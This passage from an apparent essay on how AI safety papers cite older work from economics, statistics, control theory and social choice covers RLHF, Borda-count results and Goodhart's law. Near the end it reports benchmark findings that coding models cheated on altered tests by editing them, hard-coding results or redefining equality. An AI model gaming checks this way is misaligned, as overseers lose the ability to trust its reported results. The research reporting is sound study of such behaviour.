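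Smart and colleagues also quote a 2024 study led by one of them, Shazeda Ahmed, which examined the safety community's online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. It argued that the community's proposals "have converged around a narrow set of technical solutions" and do not engage with work outside the community's ideological and disciplinary boundaries. The study offers a plausible mechanism, in which people who learn about a subject from the same forums, and then get advice and funding from the same circle, tend to know the same literature. However, it describes the community's culture and does not measure what the papers cite.

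*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports similar complaints. Language-processing researchers say that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, don't engage with mainstream academic venues and so tend to "reinvent" existing methods. The article also lists reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave the AI professor David Krueger for not publishing in those venues. Some said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, and others said that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers.

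These explanations of how older work might go unnoticed are plausible, but the article names no reinvented method and gives no numbers. The argumentation papers and the neglected work in the interpretability complaint are both computer science, so a count of references to other fields would miss them.

No one seems to search technical research systematically for results that bear on safety. The LessWrong post *Unintentional AI safety research* makes this point with the example of Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that won the US championship of a role-playing game in 1981 and 1982 by exploiting a loophole in the rules. The post's author accepts that individual safety researchers look for such work, but knows of no organized effort.

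### Who writes safety papers now

The community that these critics describe now writes only a small share of the safety papers at the main machine learning conferences. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted 55,794 papers between 2019 and 2026, excluding NeurIPS 2026. Based on their titles and abstracts, a language model classified 2,328 of these papers (4.2%) as AI safety. It put papers on truthfulness, reliability, explainability and fairness in separate categories, but the people who ran the count call this boundary fuzzy.

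| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

AI safety research had been increasing since about 2015, but about 91% of these 2,328 papers date from 2024 or later. If an author in 2026 picked references at random from this literature, nine out of ten would be no more than two years old. Rapid growth lowers the age of references in NLP, and the effect should be stronger here. The earliest conference papers are from 2019, so references from before then have to come from other AI research, other fields or early safety writing published elsewhere.

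Adversarial robustness, which deals with inputs designed to fool a model, was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Over the whole period there were 657 papers on interpretability, 457 on alignment training, 298 on adversarial robustness and 286 on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Multi-agent safety and agent foundations (the theory of rational agents), where one would most expect to find economics, had 45 and 27 papers, together 3% of the total. If conference safety papers turn out to cite little economics, the small number of papers on these two topics may be a large part of the reason.

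Another category, "control", has nine papers but little to do with control theory. In AI safety, the word usually refers to ways of keeping a model from doing damage even if it is working against its operators. Anyone who searches safety papers for references to control theory will need to distinguish the two meanings.

A second count checked the papers' affiliations and acknowledgements against a list of safety organizations, training programmes and funders. The share of safety papers with a connection to at least one of them fell from 56% in 2019 (5 of 9) to 16% in 2026 (150 of the 954 whose full text was available). Nine papers are too few to support a trend, but the 2026 share is also lower than the share for all earlier years combined, which was about a third, based on a total of about 600 connected papers out of roughly 2,300 across all years.

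Some of the fall could come from errors in the count. If the list is missing newer organizations, their papers count as unconnected, and the count also misses acknowledgments deep in an appendix. But papers from outside the listed groups rose from 4 to 804, while connected papers rose from 5 to 150, so these errors would have to be enormous to account for the difference.

The average share of references that papers give to outside fields can change over time even if nobody's citing habits do, because the mix of authors changes. To use invented percentages, if papers connected to safety organizations always gave 10% of their references to outside fields and other papers always gave 4%, the real mix of authors would make the average fall from 7.3% in 2019 to 4.9% in 2026. If the two percentages were swapped, the average would rise from 6.7% to 9.1%. Researchers would have to report the two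 groups separately to tell a change in habits from a change in authors.

It isn't known whether newcomers to AI safety cite more outside work than established researchers do. Newcomers might bring knowledge from other disciplines, or they might be machine learning researchers who cite mostly machine learning. The closest evidence comes from *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko, 2025), which covers 101,919 AI papers. It infers each author's discipline from their publication history and measures which teams wrote the sentences about ethical or social concerns. Teams made up entirely of computer scientists and engineers wrote 49.0% of these sentences in 2014 and 71.2% in 2024. The share written by teams with a member from the social sciences or humanities, but none from the natural sciences, fell from 25.7% to 3.8%.

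This is weak evidence that newcomers have a computing background. Markus and colleagues count safety together with fairness, privacy, healthcare and misinformation, so the trend for safety alone could differ. They also group engineers with computer scientists, so a control engineer who joined a machine learning team would not make the team interdisciplinary in their count.

The conference count lists citation networks as future work. One of its examples is whether papers from safety organizations cite independent ones, which would still leave out citations to other fields. But its full list of papers is public, with a link to each one, so a study of citations to other fields could start there.

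## References in AI safety research agendas, 2016 to 2026

A research agenda sets out problems that its authors want others to work on. Newcomers often use agendas as reading lists, so agendas are a reasonable place to look for a change in what AI safety papers cite.

Five prominent agendas span the decade. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes five ways a machine learning system could cause an accident, using an office-cleaning robot as its running example. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) surveys the flaws of that training method, known as RLHF. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov et al., 2024) lists 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah,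 Irpan et al., 2025) lays out Google DeepMind's plans for preventing misuse and misalignment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* grew out of an international conference.

The count below covers the complete reference lists of the 2016 and 2023 papers, so it can't show whether citing habits changed in 2025 or 2026.

### Two reference lists compared

These figures come from a hand count of the references in two papers, which were not chosen at random. Each entry, including blog posts and talks, counts once and keeps the year printed in the list, even if it is a reprint. References count as older if they are dated 2006 or earlier in the 2016 paper, or 2013 or earlier in the 2023 paper. A work counts as outside if its subject is economics, control theory, statistics or evolutionary computation, so a machine learning paper that uses statistics still counts as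 machine learning. Economics includes econometrics (statistical methods for economic data) and studies of the labour market.

| | Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Casper and colleagues, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All references | 170 | 267 |
| Older references | 36 (21%) | 13 (5%) |
| Pre-2015 references | 103 (61%) | 13 (5%) |
| Economics | 10 (6 older) | 3 (1 older) |
| Statistics | 8 (6 older) | 0 |
| Control theory | 5 (3 older) | 0 |
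| Evolutionary computation | 2 (2 older) | 0 |
| All outside references | 25 (15%) | 3 (1%) |
| Both older and outside | 17 (10%) | 1 (0.4%) |
| Mean reference age | 8.1 years | 2.5 years |
| Median reference age | 2 years | 1 year |

The numbers in the second column are much smaller than those in the first. We would expect them to be larger if early safety papers had ignored outside work and later ones had begun to cite it.

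Some of the classifications are debatable. The 2016 list includes three operations research papers on making decisions with uncertain models, which could count as control theory, and a chapter on multi-objective optimization, which could count as evolutionary computation. Counting all four would raise the outside total from 25 to 29. The 2023 list includes a chapter on accountability and a machine learning paper about a statistical ranking model, and counting both would raise its total from 3 to 5. With either or both changes, the 2016 total would still be much higher than the 2023 total.

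### How the 2016 paper uses outside work

Twelve of the 17 older outside works appear only in the section on distributional shift, which happens when a system operates in conditions unlike its training data.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) cites a statistics paper from 2000 by Hidetoshi Shimodaira on reweighting data. Suppose night-time photographs make up 10% of a system's training data but 30% of the photographs it processes in use. To estimate how well the system will perform in use, each night-time photograph should count three times as much (0.3/0.1) and each daytime one about 0.78 times as much (0.7/0.9). Amodei and colleagues explain that the estimate becomes very unreliable when the conditions in training and use differ a lot. The method also assumes that the relationship between a photograph and its correct label stays the same, which nobody can test without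 labelled data from the new conditions.

The paper then turns to econometrics for a way to manage with weaker assumptions. Its example is a linear model,

*y* = ⟨*w*\*, *x*⟩ + *v*, with E[*v* | *x*] = 0

Here the outcome *y* is a weighted sum of the inputs *x*, plus noise *v* that averages zero whatever the inputs are. This is enough to recover the weights *w*\*, even if you know nothing else about the noise. The same weights still give the smallest average squared error if the mix of inputs changes, which is what a system facing new conditions needs.

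In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Amodei and colleagues say that this approach is promising but underdeveloped in machine learning, because econometricians did most of the work on it. They cite Lars Peter Hansen's 1982 article on the generalized method of moments, which estimates a model's parameters from conditions that certain averages must satisfy, and four articles from 1949 to 1959 on related techniques. The citations are substantive, since the paper explains what econometrics has to offer and suggests that machine learning researchers build on it.

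The 2016 paper also cites a 1979 statistics article by Philip Dawid and Allan Skene on estimating how often observers make mistakes when nobody knows the right answers. The citation appears among methods that estimate a model's error rate on unlabelled data by assuming that certain errors are independent of each other.

The paper draws less on control theory. Its discussion of safe exploration, which is about how a system can try new actions without causing a disaster, describes the literature as already large and cites two surveys from 2014 and 2015. It then discusses letting a system explore freely where any mistake is recoverable. According to the paper, this "seems related to" H-infinity control, a method for designing controllers that cope with worst-case disturbances, but the paper doesn't explain how. The reference is to a 2008 reprint of a 1990s book, so the counting rule treats it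 as recent.

The paper gives more attention to reachability analysis, which works out which states a system can get to. It mentions the method in four places and describes using it to optimize performance on condition that a known, cautious policy can always return the system to safety. This description is outside the section on safe exploration, where a reader might look for control theory.

Amodei and colleagues mention both Goodhart's law and evolved circuits in their section on reward hacking, where a system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not want. The law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds roughly that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. The paper lists it as one of six sources of reward hacking. In its example, a cleaning robot's success normally correlates with how much bleach it uses, so its designers reward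 it for using bleach, and it pours the bleach down the drain. The paper also treats self-reinforcing feedback as a special case of the law, as when an advertising system enlarges popular adverts and so makes them more popular. It applies Goodhart's law to new cases but takes no formal result from economics.

The paper covers evolved circuits in one sentence, citing work from 1997 and 2002. Researchers used a genetic algorithm to evolve a circuit to keep time, but it became a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. This is evidence that, in practice, optimization exploits gaps in a stated goal. The paper doesn't say whether researchers in evolutionary computation had found ways to prevent such results.

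### What the 2016 paper leaves out

The same paper also contains good evidence for the critics. It says there is less prior work on wrongly specified objectives than on exploration or distributional shift. This may have been true within machine learning, but the paper cites none of the economic research on rewarding people whose effort is hard to observe.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes what economists call a principal–agent problem, but doesn't cite their large literature on it. A footnote on hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one agent delegates tasks to others, observes that the lower-level agents may not serve the top-level agent's real goals, just as the top-level agent may not serve a human's. The footnote calls this an intriguing analogy that may be worth pursuing. The paper also says that avoiding side effects is really about avoiding "negative externalities",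 another term from economics, without a reference. Few readers would expect a reference for externalities, but one on delegation would have given them a starting point for pursuing the analogy.

A paper can cite a lot of older economics but omit the part relevant to its main problem. The 2016 paper, for example, has many economics references, but most are to econometrics.

The list also contains errors that don't show up in a count. For the generalized method of moments, it cites Walter Powell and Laurel Smith-Doerr's 1994 chapter on networks in a handbook of economic sociology. The intended source may have been a chapter by a different Powell, published the same year in a handbook of econometrics. The reference for hypothesis testing is a review of a textbook instead of the textbook, and one paper on advertising systems appears twice, as a preprint and as a journal article. *Concrete Problems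 in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) says that the 2016 paper surveys 170 papers. The list has 170 entries, but they include open letters, talks, blog posts and a recording of someone exploiting a bug in *Super Mario World*.

### What the 2023 paper cites instead

In their introduction, Casper and colleagues write that RLHF has its roots in revealed preference theory, an economic theory for inferring what people want from what they choose. They cite a 2016 textbook, although the theory dates from the 1930s. Citing a textbook is sensible because a reader will learn more from it than from the original article, but anyone who judges the age of ideas by the dates of the works cited will take this one to be seven years old when it is more than 80.

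The only older work cited from outside the field is a 1986 handbook chapter by the economist Amartya Sen on social choice, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. The paper says that researchers should use social choice theory to analyse RLHF and ask whether its way of combining preferences is acceptable, but it doesn't do this analysis itself. The third economics reference is a 2023 study of how language models may affect jobs. The reference list doesn't include the 1952 statistics paper behind the usual model of pairwise comparisons.

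Eight of the 13 older references are about machine learning or related computing, including three on inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. The other five are from outside computing, but most are not from the four fields counted here. They are Sen's chapter, a chapter on accountability, a book on the history of experimental science, a history of drug trials, and the 1978 Belmont Report on the ethics of research with human subjects. The last three support the paper's discussion of governance.

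"Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" asks whether RLHF might stand for "Rehashing Lessons from Historical Failures". It answers that RLHF's individual components have a history of difficulties, which it locates in human-computer interaction and AI safety. The paper is openly concerned about repeating old mistakes, but it looks for them mostly in neighbouring parts of computing.

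### Does the difference show a change in habits?

The 2023 list is 57% longer than the 2016 list but has fewer older references, 13 instead of 36. The number of older references from other fields falls from 17 to 1. Longer lists therefore don't explain the smaller share of older works here, though they account for much of the fall in that share in language-processing research.

The share of references from before 2015 fell from 61% in the 2016 paper to 5% in the 2023 paper. Most of this drop is due to the fixed cutoff, since 2015 was further in the past by 2023. But if the 2023 paper's references had been as old relative to it as the 2016 paper's were, about 22% would still have come from before 2015, more than four times the actual share.

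The 2023 references are also more recent than is typical in AI research. Their mean age is about half that of references in papers at leading AI conferences, and a third that of references in machine learning papers on arXiv. More than half (152 of 267) are from 2022 or 2023.

The papers' different subjects probably explain much of the difference. The 2016 paper covers five broad problems, including distributional shift, a classic topic in statistics. The 2023 paper covers one training method, which researchers began to apply to deep learning in its present form in 2017. The 2016 paper cites 12 of its older outside works only in the section on distributional shift. Without them it would have five, against one in the 2023 paper, and a few personal choices about what to cite could account for a difference that small.

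Both papers discuss reward hacking, so comparing those sections partly controls for their difference in subject. The 2016 section cites 26 works, three of which are older works from outside the field: Goodhart's book and the two works on evolved circuits. The 2023 paper's section on reward hacking and misgeneralization cites 13 works, 12 of them from 2018 or later. For the claim that optimizing an imperfect measure backfires, it cites Keith Hoskin's chapter on accountability and two recent papers, one of which has the section's only mention of Goodhart, in its title. It cites a 2020 DeepMind blog post about systems that exploit gaps in their objectives instead of the works on evolved circuits.

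By 2023, AI safety had its own literature on reward hacking. Authors could cite a safety paper that had already taken an example from economics or evolutionary computation, instead of going to those fields themselves. This would explain the fall in citations to other fields even if authors were still as curious about them. However, readers now need an extra step to reach the original research, and they may never take it.

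### Authorship

A single author can also have a large effect on a paper's references. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the 2016 paper's six authors, had recently written about estimating a model's errors without labelled data, and the paper cites four of his works. One of these, on checking the safety of physical systems, is among the five control theory references. His interests closely match the section on distributional shift, so many of the paper's citations from other fields may reflect his expertise rather than the habits of safety researchers in 2016.

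The 2018 debate paper supports this explanation. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano wrote it with Geoffrey Irving, two years after co-writing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The earlier paper has 25 outside references, and the debate paper has at most one. Because the papers share two authors and are only two years apart, the difference seems to come more from the topic and the other co-authors than from a change of era.

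The agendas also share authors. Seven of the 32 people who wrote the 2023 paper, including Stephen Casper and David Krueger, also worked on the 2024 agenda by Anwar and colleagues. Two others, Anca Dragan and David Lindner, co-wrote Google DeepMind's agenda. Yoshua Bengio and Tegan Maharaj worked on the 2024 agenda and sit on the steering committee of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. If these papers had similar reference lists, it would partly be because some of the same people wrote them.

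### The later agendas

Anwar and colleagues describe "extensive referencing of contemporary literature" as one of their agenda's strengths, because they want it to help junior researchers find a project. The agenda has about 100 pages of text before its references, which are listed in order of first citation. Only six of roughly the first 120 references are from 2014 or earlier, about the same share as in the 2023 paper. These six cover topics such as the structure of human mental abilities, general systems theory, and whether school science tests are good benchmarks for AI. None clearly belongs to any of the four outside fields.

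Those references come from the introduction and the opening discussions of how language models learn and what they can do, where recent machine learning papers are bound to dominate. Later chapters cite a wider range of work. For example, the agenda cites a 2010 report by American financial regulators on that year's "flash crash", a sudden collapse and recovery in share prices, to show how automated agents can disrupt institutions built for people. One of the agenda's major contributors is an economist, Anton Korinek, and it has a chapter on effects on work, inequality and development. Its economics references are therefore probably concentrated in that chapter and about what AI does to the economy. Counting these together with references to economics about incentives would overstate how much economists have influenced the design of safer systems.

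The agenda's definition of safety cites *Engineering a Safer World* by Nancy Leveson, an aerospace engineer who treats accidents partly as failures of control. The reference list dates the book to 2016, but it first came out several years earlier, so a count based on listed dates would again miss an older work.

The agenda also deliberately leaves out several topics, including cooperative AI, the theory of agency and systems whose safety can be formally proved. These are among the topics where you would most expect to find economics or control theory. The agenda criticizes AI companies' agendas for concentrating on the research directions each company favours, and contrasts them with its own varied group of academic authors.

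That criticism predates Google DeepMind's 2025 agenda, but it is fair to ask whether it applies there too. All 30 authors worked at the company when they contributed. Shah and colleagues were explaining a strategy that includes identifying dangerous abilities, restricting access to them and monitoring models. Such a paper has less reason than a survey to review old alternatives, so a short list of outside works would be weak evidence that its authors didn't know about those alternatives.

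*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has yet another purpose, which is to identify points on which a varied group of researchers broadly agreed. Its compilers started from the *International AI Safety Report* and other recent statements of research priorities, then revised the text over several rounds of comments from conference participants. This process favours work that most participants already know, because someone would have to propose an unfamiliar economics paper from 1975 and others would have to accept it. However, any of the dozens of people at the conference could have suggested one.

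## Learning from human preferences: citations to statistics and social choice

The papers that introduced the main training methods cite the 1952 statistics paper behind RLHF's central formula, but Casper and colleagues' survey of RLHF does not. The methods papers don't cite social choice research, which studies how groups should decide when their members disagree. That research appears in the RLHF literature mainly from 2023 onwards.

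### From comparisons to scores

RLHF relies on a reward model, a neural network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and can then score any answer.

The Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, connects scores to choices. If two outputs have scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the chance that a person prefers the first is

*P* = exp(*r*₁) / (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂))

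where exp(*r*) is the number 2.718 raised to the power *r*. Scores of 1 and 0 give 2.718/3.718, or about 73%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 11 and 10 also give 73%.

Training estimates the unknown scores from people's choices by adjusting the scores to make those choices as likely as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picks the first output and 1.31 if they pick the second, so less likely choices shift the scores more.

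In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled this approach up to modern neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of one- or two-second clips of simulated robots or Atari games and picked the clip in which better things happened. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The researchers assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, since people make mistakes even when one clip is much better. This assumption lowers the 73% in the example to 71%.

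### Five works to look for

A quick way to check whether a paper credits older research is to search its reference list by name for well-known older works, called *marker works* here. Four of the five used here are about how individuals make choices: Louis Thurstone's 1927 article on comparative judgement, Bradley and Terry's 1952 article, Duncan Luce's 1959 book on choice, and Robin Plackett's 1975 article on rankings. The fifth, Kenneth Arrow's 1951 book *Social Choice and Individual Values*, is about group decisions.

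The table covers the complete reference lists of Christiano and colleagues' paper and three others. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a widely used method that trains a chatbot on people's choices without a separate reward model. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analysed what RLHF does when the people giving feedback want different things. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argued for using research on group decisions. A dash in the table means the work is not on that paper's list.

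| Paper | Thurstone | Bradley and Terry | Luce | Plackett | Arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | – | Used | Token | – | – |
| Rafailov and colleagues, 2023 | – | Used | Token | Used | – |
| Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2023 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Conitzer and colleagues, 2024 | – | – | – | – | Used |

Christiano and colleagues list 45 references, six of them at least ten years old. Four of the six appear in one paragraph about the formula: Bradley and Terry's article, Luce's book, a 1957 article by the psychologist Roger Shepard, and Arpad Elo's 1978 book on chess ratings. The training method depends on Bradley and Terry's article. The other three are token citations, but they help readers see that the formula is a special case of a rule from psychology and works like a chess rating.

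For Rafailov and colleagues, the 1952 model carries the main argument. RLHF usually rewards high-scoring answers but penalizes the chatbot for drifting too far from its original behaviour. For the best possible chatbot under that goal, the score of an answer is

*r* = *β* log(*π*/*π*₀) + *β* log *Z*

Here *π* and *π*₀ are the probabilities that the new and original chatbots give the answer, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. *Z* is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, which would take too long to compute. But two answers to the same prompt have the same *Z*, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between their scores, so *Z* cancels out. Developers can then fit the chatbot directly to people's choices. Rafailov and colleagues also extend the method to Plackett's model of full rankings, and mention Luce only in the model's name, "Plackett–Luce".

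Siththaranjan and colleagues discuss the "Bradley-Terry-Luce" and "Thurstone-Mosteller" models but cite none of the five marker works. For these models, they cite a 2014 machine learning paper and a 2001 paper on image quality. They would score zero on a check for marker works, even though they draw more on older research on voting than either of the papers that introduced a training method.

### The question the formula leaves open

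The Bradley–Terry model gives each output one score, so it treats disagreement as noise around a shared opinion. That was reasonable for the 2017 robots, because the contractors were told, for example, to prefer whichever robot moved right faster. It is less reasonable for chatbots. In a human study of summaries by Rafailov and colleagues, people agreed with each other only 65% of the time on one set of comparisons. Some of those summaries may have been about equally good, but two groups with opposite tastes could produce the same scores.

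Social choice theory includes many rules for combining such preferences. One of the oldest is the Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda promoted in eighteenth-century France. With three options, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last.

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |

A gets 3 × 2 = 6 points, B gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, and C gets 2. B wins, although three of the five voters prefer A to B.

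B wins only because C is on the ballot; without C, A would win by three votes to two. A defender of the rule could point out that two voters rank A last and nobody ranks B last. But every voter ranks C directly below B, so C could be the same answer as B with slightly worse wording. Social choice theorists call such options clones, and a chatbot can produce any number of them.

Arrow proved that no voting rule avoids every problem of this kind. When there are at least three options, the only rules that meet three conditions make one person a dictator. The rule must turn any set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and rank any two options using only people's preferences between those two.

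### RLHF as a Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard preference learning ranks outputs in the same order as the Borda count. The result holds when data is unlimited, every pair of outputs is equally likely to be compared, and the reward model can give any output any score.

They define an output's Borda count as its average chance of being preferred to the alternatives. In the example, 60% of voters prefer A to B and 60% prefer A to C, so A averages 60%. B averages 70%, because 40% prefer it to A and 100% prefer it to C. C averages 20%. These averages are the earlier points divided by ten.

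The theorem holds because, in the simplest version, training converges to scores that make each output's average predicted chance of winning equal its actual average. An output with a higher score has a higher predicted average, so ranking outputs by score gives the same order as ranking them by their actual averages. Fitting the model to the five voters gives scores of about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. These scores imply that 58% of people prefer B to A, but the true figure is 40%.

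Borda counts can also fail people in the minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions and learns from its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grants less, which greatly harms the students who need them and slightly benefits everyone else. With only two options, the Borda count is a majority vote, which ignores how strongly people feel. The researchers also proved that no method can always recover average strength of feeling from comparisons alone.

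They then tested a real dataset in which people had judged half the pairs on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. A reward model trained on all of it scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of prompts designed to trick chatbots, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness half. Voting theory had helped to diagnose this problem, but the remedy came from elsewhere. They learned a range of possible scores for each answer and judged the answer by the low end. The best version cut the 25% figure to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

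### An old theorem

Much of the Borda result was already known. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces its key equation to an article on tournament results that Ernst Zermelo published in the 1920s. Bradley and Terry found the equation independently in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957, and two others restated it in 1969 and 1983. All of them assumed that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. In 2009, Lowell Bruce Anderson and colleagues published a version close to the modern one in the journal *Social Choice and Welfare*.

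Siththaranjan and colleagues cite none of these, but they credit a 2014 machine learning paper with similar results and note that it didn't consider hidden differences between the people giving feedback.

This is stronger evidence of rediscovery than the debate paper's neglect of argumentation research, because here others had already published the specific theorem. The rediscovery seems to have done little harm, however, because the proof is short and most of the 2023 paper is about consequences for RLHF that the earlier authors had no reason to consider.

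This kind of rediscovery also happens outside AI safety. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) recounts that Zermelo described the model more than twenty years before Bradley and Terry did.

### A paper written to connect the fields

*Alignment Gaps* complains that alignment researchers overlook social choice, including in work on RLHF and DPO, though its author acknowledges that some had begun to suggest using it. Conitzer and colleagues made that suggestion at length in a paper that grew out of a December 2023 workshop in Berkeley. The paper has twelve authors, including philosophers, a mathematician and alignment researchers. They hoped that lessons from social choice would help people avoid "naïve mistakes and reinventing the wheel".

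In one example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 voters rank three options, and three well-known voting rules produce three different winners. A developer who combines feedback therefore has to choose a rule, even if only by default. Conitzer and colleagues propose that developers choose the voting rule explicitly in advance, have several people rank the same answers, and use the rule to combine their rankings before training the reward model on them.

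They also take specific results from older work. Suppose two people rate an answer 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves a 3. The average is 5, but the third person can lower it to 4 by reporting a 0. If the developer uses the median instead, the result is 6 either way. They cite a 1980 article by the economist Hervé Moulin for the median's resistance to this kind of exaggeration. They also cite Nicolaus Tideman's 1987 article for the definition of clones, and warn that the Borda count handles clones badly.

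The connection seems to have spread through a small group. Anand Siththaranjan and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who co-wrote the survey by Casper and colleagues, published the Borda result in December 2023. Rachel Freedman, who also co-wrote the survey, worked with Conitzer on the 2024 paper.

### What later papers cite

Later papers on social choice and alignment generally cite the original works as well as the paper by Conitzer and colleagues that connected the two fields. *Representative Social Choice* (2024) cites both Arrow and the Conitzer paper. Halpern and colleagues cite the Conitzer paper along with Borda's essay, Thurstone, Bradley and Terry, and Luce. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) cites the Conitzer paper and a 1984 article by the social choice theorist Peter Fishburn.

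Some of these papers apply the older ideas. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 work to explain a weakness of RLHF. A Borda count can reject an option that would beat every other one head to head, such as option A in the example above. In *Differential Voting* (2026), An, Nakshbandi and Du designed training penalties that reproduce other voting rules, including one that ranks options by how many majority contests they win. Halpern and colleagues describe a way to make reward models less sensitive to near-duplicate answers by giving less weight to answers with many close neighbours.

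Papers on preference learning in general are a better test, because their authors have less reason to know the voting literature. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) discusses cyclic preferences, in which A is preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Such cycles are named after Condorcet, but the source for this discussion is a recent machine learning paper by Rémi Munos and colleagues. The discussion of disagreement between people also relies on recent machine learning research.

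Papers sometimes cite a recent paper for the Borda result instead of the older ones. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) credits it to Siththaranjan and colleagues alone. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* has an almost identical sentence that also credits the 2009 article. A reader of the first paper would have to follow another reference to learn that the result came from outside AI, and even then would not find the 2009 article.

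Differences in vocabulary can hide a connection to older work. Munos and colleagues proposed training a chatbot so that people prefer its answers at least half the time, whichever other chatbot it is compared with. Halpern and colleagues explain that, in the simplest setting, this is the same as a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which Fishburn developed. Machine learning researchers had rediscovered the rule in 2015 and called it the "von Neumann winner". Rafailov and colleagues cite the 2015 version, but a search for "von Neumann winner" would not have led them to Fishburn.

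Citations to social choice may have increased more because specialists in that field started writing about alignment than because existing alignment researchers changed what they cite. Vincent Conitzer and Ariel Procaccia, who co-wrote the 2026 survey, co-edited the standard handbook on computational social choice in 2016. Researchers like them already knew the older works when they began writing about alignment. Their example doesn't show whether such papers also change what other alignment researchers cite.

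Counting citations by date and field would miss some of the influence of social choice theory. A paper that cited only Conitzer and colleagues would count as citing no older or outside work, because their paper is recent and was published at a machine learning conference.

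## Reward hacking: citations to economics and evolutionary computation

Developers now train and grade AI coding systems by running tests on the code they write. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often such systems pass the tests without doing the work. They took ordinary programming tasks and altered a test so that it contradicted the instructions. In one task, the correct answer to a counting problem was 2, but the altered test required 3. They instructed the systems to leave the tests alone and to stop on finding a faulty one, so any pass meant that a system had cheated.

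OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered tasks in a set built from real software projects, but only 2.9% in a set of short, self-contained problems. Some systems edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognized the test and returned the required result, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison returned true. This is reward hacking, and newer models still do it. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) used an environment from which the answers could not leak, and nearly every model still searched for them, mostly on the hardest problems.

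Authors who write about reward hacking have plenty of older work to cite from economics, management research and evolutionary computation.

### Goodhart, Kerr, and Holmström and Milgrom

Charles Goodhart was an adviser at the Bank of England when he wrote the 1975 paper behind Goodhart's law. He observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers rely on it to control something. The paper is about the British money supply and contains no general theorem.

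In 1975, Steven Kerr published "On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B" in a management journal. He collected cases of organizations that reward one behaviour but want another, such as universities that hope for good teaching but promote people for their research.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom formalized the problem in 1991 with a mathematical model in which a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. Their best-known example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores. The teacher spends more time preparing pupils for the test and less on skills that are hard to measure, such as creative thinking.

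A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose the teacher has ten hours a week to divide between the two tasks, and each task yields the square root of the hours spent on it, so extra hours help less and less. The school values both results equally, and so does the teacher, until the school offers a bonus for test results. If the bonus makes test results count *m* times as much to the teacher, the teacher chooses the hours *t* and *c* that maximize

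*m*√*t* + √*c*, with *t* + *c* = 10

At the best split, moving a minute from one task to the other gains nothing, which happens when *t* is *m*² times *c*.

| Weight on test results (*m*) | Hours on tests | Hours on creative thinking | Test results | Creative thinking | Total value to the school |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bonus) | 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
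| 3 | 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

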